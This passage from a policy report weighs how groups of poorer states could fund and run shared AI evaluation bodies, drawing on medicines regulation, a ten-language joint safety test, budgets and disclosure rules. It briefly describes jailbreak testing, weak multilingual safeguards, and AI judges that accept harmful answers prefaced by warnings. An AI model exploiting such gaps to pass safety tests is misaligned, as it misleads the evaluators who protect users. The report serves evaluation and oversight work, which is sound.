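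| Trusted assessors | WHO lets national officials read its full reports, and has used reviewers from poorer countries | Partly. Skilled testers exist, but mostly in rich countries, and few know the local languages |
| Stable funding | Aid cuts cost WHO experienced staff, and one vacancy slowed the Caribbean office | Mostly no. Few host states pay for evaluators, although fees from providers could help |
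| National power to act | Recommendations had little effect where laws or regulators were weak | Partly. Many states can refuse a contract or block an app, but few can require a provider to submit its model for testing |
| An unchanged product | Authorities review changes to a product after approving it | No for models on a provider's servers. Yes for a downloaded copy that nobody modifies |

Countries can improve the first four with money, contracts and new laws. The fifth is harder, because providers improve their models every few months. If assessments took 12 months, ZaZiBoNa's median, assessors would often finish their report after the provider had replaced the model.

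Medicines change too, but manufacturers have to report the changes, and the Caribbean office can suspend its recommendation if they don't. Reviewing changes takes time even for WHO. Its *Report on the performance of PQT on key performance indicators* (2024) gives a median of 94 days in 2023 for a first response to a major change in a prequalified active ingredient. A provider might update a chatbot several times in that period.

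A ministry could ask the provider to keep the tested version available until assessors have checked the next one. But this would delay improvements, and a provider that finds a dangerous fault should not have to wait three months to fix it. Medicines regulators face a similar problem and treat small changes differently from large ones. WHO's target for a first response is 45 days for a change that requires immediate notification, 60 for a minor change and 90 for a major one. For AI, the provider could make an urgent fix at once and notify the assessors the same day, while a new model would have to pass the full test before it replaced the old one.

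## Could a region run a shared AI evaluation body?

Ten states together could probably afford a small body that tests AI models in their languages. No region outside the European Union appears to have one yet. Governments announced several AI institutes and networks in 2025 and 2026, but few have published a test of a model.

### What exists so far

The main exception is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and Britain, which coordinates it. The members removed "safety" from the name in December 2025, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports. They completed their first guide to good evaluation practice at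 a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network has published three joint tests, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none after July 2025. Most of the other initiatives are still at an early stage.

| Initiative | Status in December 2026 | Published model tests |
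|---|---|---|
| International network | Ten members, regular meetings | Three joint tests, 2024–25 |
| ASEAN AI safety network | Plan backed by Southeast Asian governments in 2025 | None known |
| Eswatini's AI Safety and Standards Centre | Launched on 27 October 2026 | None known; its laboratory is only a proposal |
| Namibia's National AI Institute | Opened on 23 September 2026 | None known |
| BRICS evaluation mechanism | Proposed by South Africa on 13 September 2026 | None |

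The ASEAN network could start with *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), an existing safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures.

Eswatini's centre is a partnership between the national standards authority and AICE Africa, the Kenyan research organisation that struggled with privacy rules. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the centre will first modernise the authority's own operations, then offer training and services to industry. The proposed laboratory would test AI systems with African languages and conditions in mind. The centre may also certify products, but first it needs proven methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

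Namibia's research commission organised its AI institute around four gaps it found in a national assessment (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*). The institute is less than three months old, so it is too early to expect test results.

President Cyril Ramaphosa made the South African proposal at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Russia and Brazil. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) quotes his call for "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI". He also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity.

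### A joint test in ten languages

The network's multilingual test is the closest existing model for a regional body. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, run in early 2025 by institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain.

They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili (Swahili).

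The full test had 699 requests in English covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). People and translation software produced more than 6,000 translations, which native speakers checked. Singapore's institute then ran the tests in all ten languages on its own software. Australia repeated the Mandarin test, and Japan repeated the Japanese one.

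A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Native speakers also judged the answers, and their verdict was final when they disagreed with the model.

On average, 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's were acceptable. Scores in other languages were mostly slightly lower than in English. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

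In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry would want to know which model to avoid, but the report calls them only "Model A" and "Model B". The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods. A regional body that advises buyers would have to name the models when it publishes their scores.

The test had other limits. The institutes used results from a single run per language, most languages had few reviewers, and some received only part of the test. The requests also didn't always fit local law. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that one request meant to test copyright violations used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A body that serves ten countries would often have this problem, since an answer can be illegal in one member state and harmless in another.

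Kenya's institute marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the network's next joint test, which covered AI agents, it also wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any of the joint tests. Canada, a much richer country, did not run one either, so money alone does not explain who ran the models. The two institutes may have agreed to specialise. Whatever the reason, an institute that only writes and marks questions cannot repeat the test by itself after a model changes.

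### What would a shared body cost?

Existing institutes give a rough idea of the range of budgets and staffing. Britain's had $65 million in 2025 and employs more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before release and funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants. The EU's AI Office has $51 million and more than 125 staff, but many of them enforce the AI Act rather than test models. Canada's institute has $36.5 million over five years, or about $7 million a year.

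Simple tests can be very cheap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes one in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog that ran on a single consumer computer in about two hours. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but gave 35 (about 9 percent) to 375 requests in the other languages. A ministry could easily afford this test, but it would still need people who could tell whether the translations and safety verdicts were right.

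The illustrative budget below is for ten states. A small body reads the evidence that providers produce and tests models only in local languages and for local uses. A full laboratory also tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

| Yearly cost | Small body | Full laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | $0.96 million (12 people at $80,000) | $9.00 million (60 people at $150,000) |
| Native speakers | $0.34 million | $0.34 million |
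| Computing and model access | $0.15 million | $3.92 million |
| Outside specialists | $0.20 million | $1.00 million |
| Office, security, travel and legal advice | $0.35 million | $3.50 million |
| Total | $2.00 million | $17.76 million |

The figure for native speakers assumes that the body tests six products in 20 languages four times a year, with 300 questions per product in each language. Two people mark every answer, taking three minutes each, which adds up to 14,400 hours a year. Writing and checking new questions takes another 8,000 hours. At $15 an hour, the total is $336,000.

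The small body's budget for computing and model access is about four times what Stanford's HELM project paid to access closed models. The laboratory would spend about $3.07 million to rent four sets of chips for a year at $64,000 a month each, the highest price Dias found. The remaining $850,000 would pay for 10,000 long hacking tests at $85 each.

Salaries are the least certain part of the estimate. If the small body's staff cost 50% more, its total would rise to about $2.5 million.

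The members could pay half of the budget in equal shares and the other half in proportion to GDP. Suppose one state has 40 percent of the group's combined GDP, three have 12 percent each and six have 4 percent each. The largest would pay 25 percent of the budget, the middle three 11 percent each and the smallest six 7 percent each.

| Member | Small body, per year | Full laboratory, per year |
|---|---|---|
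| The large state | $500,000 | $4.4 million |
| Each of the three middle-sized states | $220,000 | $2.0 million |
| Each of the six small states | $140,000 | $1.2 million |

A small state's share of the small body's budget would be less than the cost of two of the body's employees. The large state would pay a quarter of the budget. If it left, the others would have to pay a third more each or accept fewer tests, so the founding agreement should require two years' notice of withdrawal.

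### A small body or a full laboratory?

The small body is the better choice for most regions because it would do work that nobody else is likely to do. The laboratory costs almost nine times as much, and most of the extra money would go to repeating tests that the British and American institutes already run. The larger budget would also not secure the access those institutes have, because each provider decides who may test its closed models without safeguards and may refuse even a laboratory with 60 excellent engineers.

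A region might want its own laboratory because foreign testers may stop sharing their results or overlook the region's concerns. Adan and colleagues provide some support for this in a study of twelve African evaluation projects. They judged the evaluators highly independent in only two, a Ugandan speech-recognition study and a South African study of sentiment in local languages. In both, African teams controlled the design, computing power and money. Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others to run them were partially independent at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this link between controlling resources and independence follows partly from how they define independence.

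But the two independent projects were small. The Ugandan study used about 20 hours on specialised chips, paid for by a grant, and the South African team used its university's hardware and some rented computing power. A small body with its own budget could therefore work independently on the questions it chose, and would depend on foreign institutes only for tests of dangerous abilities.

Neighbours may also be able to share equipment. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) notes that South Africa's national supercomputing centre already serves researchers across southern Africa. It also describes LatAm-GPT, a Latin American language model to which more than thirty institutions have contributed data while generally keeping ownership of it. National teams could similarly contribute test questions to a shared body while keeping ownership of them.

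A small body could later grow by sending two or three engineers to the international network's joint tests. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in those tests get direct access to the models, lead part of the work, and keep the right to use the tools and questions afterwards. Without those rights, the engineers would gain experience but might not be able to repeat the test at home.

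### Why would providers cooperate?

For most of its work, the small body would need only the access any paying customer has. Providers could still shut it out, because they can close accounts that send harmful requests. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models also risk legal threats. Member governments should therefore sign contracts that let the body test the exact product on sale and bar the provider from closing its accounts for doing so. They could use parity clauses to obtain the safety documents it reads.

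Providers would benefit in return, because one Swahili test could satisfy several governments and native speakers would find faults that the company had missed. IANS' *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to exchange technical information with South Korea's institute for safety assessments that reflect the Korean language and society. Ten poorer states could not count on the same cooperation, because South Korea has a rich market and an established institute. They would have a better chance after publishing a first round of useful results from ordinary access.

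### Who hears about a fault first?

If an AI assistant for nurses recommends a dangerous dose in Swahili, every ministry that uses it needs to know immediately. But if the body finds a prompt that gets a model to write working malware, sending it to ten governments could help attackers before the provider fixes the problem.

The body could tell the provider and all members on the same day that a fault exists, how serious it is and which uses to suspend. Only the provider would get the exact request that triggers the fault. The body would publish its findings once the provider had fixed the fault or after 30 days, whichever came first, and leave out any wording that could still help an attacker. The provider could correct factual errors but not delay publication. The country that hosts the office should not receive any information before the other members.

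### Members that do not pay or do not agree

Tanzania would benefit from a Swahili test that Kenya had paid for. If Tanzania then stopped paying, Kenya might wonder why it should continue. The body could address this by publishing the main results for everyone but letting only paying members choose which languages and products to test. This would be better than keeping safety warnings secret from non-members, which would be cruel and would not work for long. Tanzania could read the Swahili results for a general chatbot without paying, but it would have to pay for tests of its own benefits service. Donors could cover the poorest members' shares, although the body should be able to survive if the aid stops.

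Disagreements about what to test may be harder to settle. A BRICS mechanism would include China, which is home to several providers, and Chinese officials might resist a critical report on a Chinese model. The American testing institute will also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the existing network's discussions, according to NIST (2026), the agency that houses it. Twenty-nine countries, ten of them African, signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Some members of a regional body will be closer to Washington and others to Beijing.

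A body of only host states would avoid the most direct conflict. Members could also agree on the questions and scoring before anyone knows which models will do badly, and let the director publish the results without a vote. Each government would then decide how to respond to the results, as with the shared assessments of medicines.

Governments may also disagree about what makes a chatbot safe. One might ask the body to count criticism of its president as harmful. The founding agreement should limit tests to harms that all members recognise, such as dangerous medical advice, fraud and sexual images of real people. Any government could still censor a chatbot under its own laws, but it could not use the body's results to justify doing so.

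Unclear responsibilities can do as much damage as political disputes. Sharma and Munga describe how delays and confusion about who did what hampered an Indian project that linked universities and hospitals in India and Africa. The agreement should name one person in each member state who is responsible for receiving results and acting on them.

### Staff and money from the industry

A good test engineer could earn several times $80,000 at an AI company, and the Caribbean medicines office showed how much one vacancy can slow a shared regulator. The small body can limit the disruption from departures because it might need only three or four such engineers among its twelve staff. Translators, nurses and lawyers are harder for AI companies to hire away. Two people should know how to run each test, and universities could lend staff for a year or two. Some engineers will still leave, but those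 who join a local bank or ministry will remain useful to the region.

Support from AI providers is a more serious threat to independence, because a company might offer free access to its models and the body could come to depend on it. Every project in Adan and colleagues' sample that relied on outside infrastructure had access to it for only a limited time. But computing and model access cost $150,000 in the small body's budget, less than a tenth of the total, so the members can pay for them themselves.

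Rich governments accept industry money as well. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to a research project run by Britain's institute, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money supports research on keeping AI systems under control, which creates less of a conflict of interest than paying for an evaluation of OpenAI's own products would.

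The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter terms for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings. A regional body could adopt these rules and charge each provider a fixed fee before testing begins. If fees never exceeded a fifth of its income, the body could stay open even if it lost the largest provider's support.

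### Reports that arrive too late

The multilingual joint test dates from February 2025, and its detailed report from June. By then the results were already old for a buyer, because Google had released Gemma 3, the successor to one of the two models tested, in March.

A regional body could work much faster if it wrote less. Reviewers in all 20 languages can work at the same time, and each needs about two days to mark a product's answers. If the body kept some questions in reserve, it could test an updated product in about a week and publish two pages of results with the date and the exact version. The extra marking would cost about $9,000. The body could later publish longer reports on the few products that many agencies use.

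The results would still go out of date whenever a provider changed its model without telling anyone. Each result should therefore expire, perhaps six months after the test, or sooner if the provider replaces the model.

### Can AI do the testing?

AI can already translate questions, send them to a model thousands of times, mark the answers and summarise long safety reports. It can also build the fake websites and company networks used to test agents. This makes a regional body more feasible than it was a few years ago.

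Replacing one of the two human reviewers with an AI judge would save the small body about $92,000 a year, or less than 5 percent of its budget. This assumes that a second person would look at only the 15 percent of answers on which the judge and the first reviewer disagreed, which would cut marking from 14,400 hours a year to 8,280.

Replacing both reviewers would save more but could make the results worthless. In the multilingual joint test, the AI judge disagreed with people on 15 percent of the Telugu answers and almost 19 percent of the Japanese ones. On a test of 300 answers, 15 percent means 45 disputed answers. If the ministry wants to know whether the true rate of dangerous answers is below 1 percent, that threshold corresponds to only three answers. Vij and colleagues found that the judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Reviewers who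 checked only the answers it had flagged would miss these.

A judge from the same company as the tested model brings further risks. In the test run on a consumer computer, Meta had developed the tested model, the translation software and the judge. If all three made the same mistake about a Yoruba expression, the test would not reveal it. A judge may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. If the judge runs on the provider's servers, the provider can see the test questions and may change the judge between rounds, which could change a model's score even if its answers stay the same.

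The institutes in the joint test chose a judge unrelated to either tested model, and a regional body can do the same. It should download an open-weight judge so that the questions stay on its own computers, and keep the same version for a year so that the scores remain comparable. In every batch, it could also hide 50 answers that native speakers have already marked. If the judge gets more than two or three of them wrong in Hausa, people should mark all the Hausa answers.
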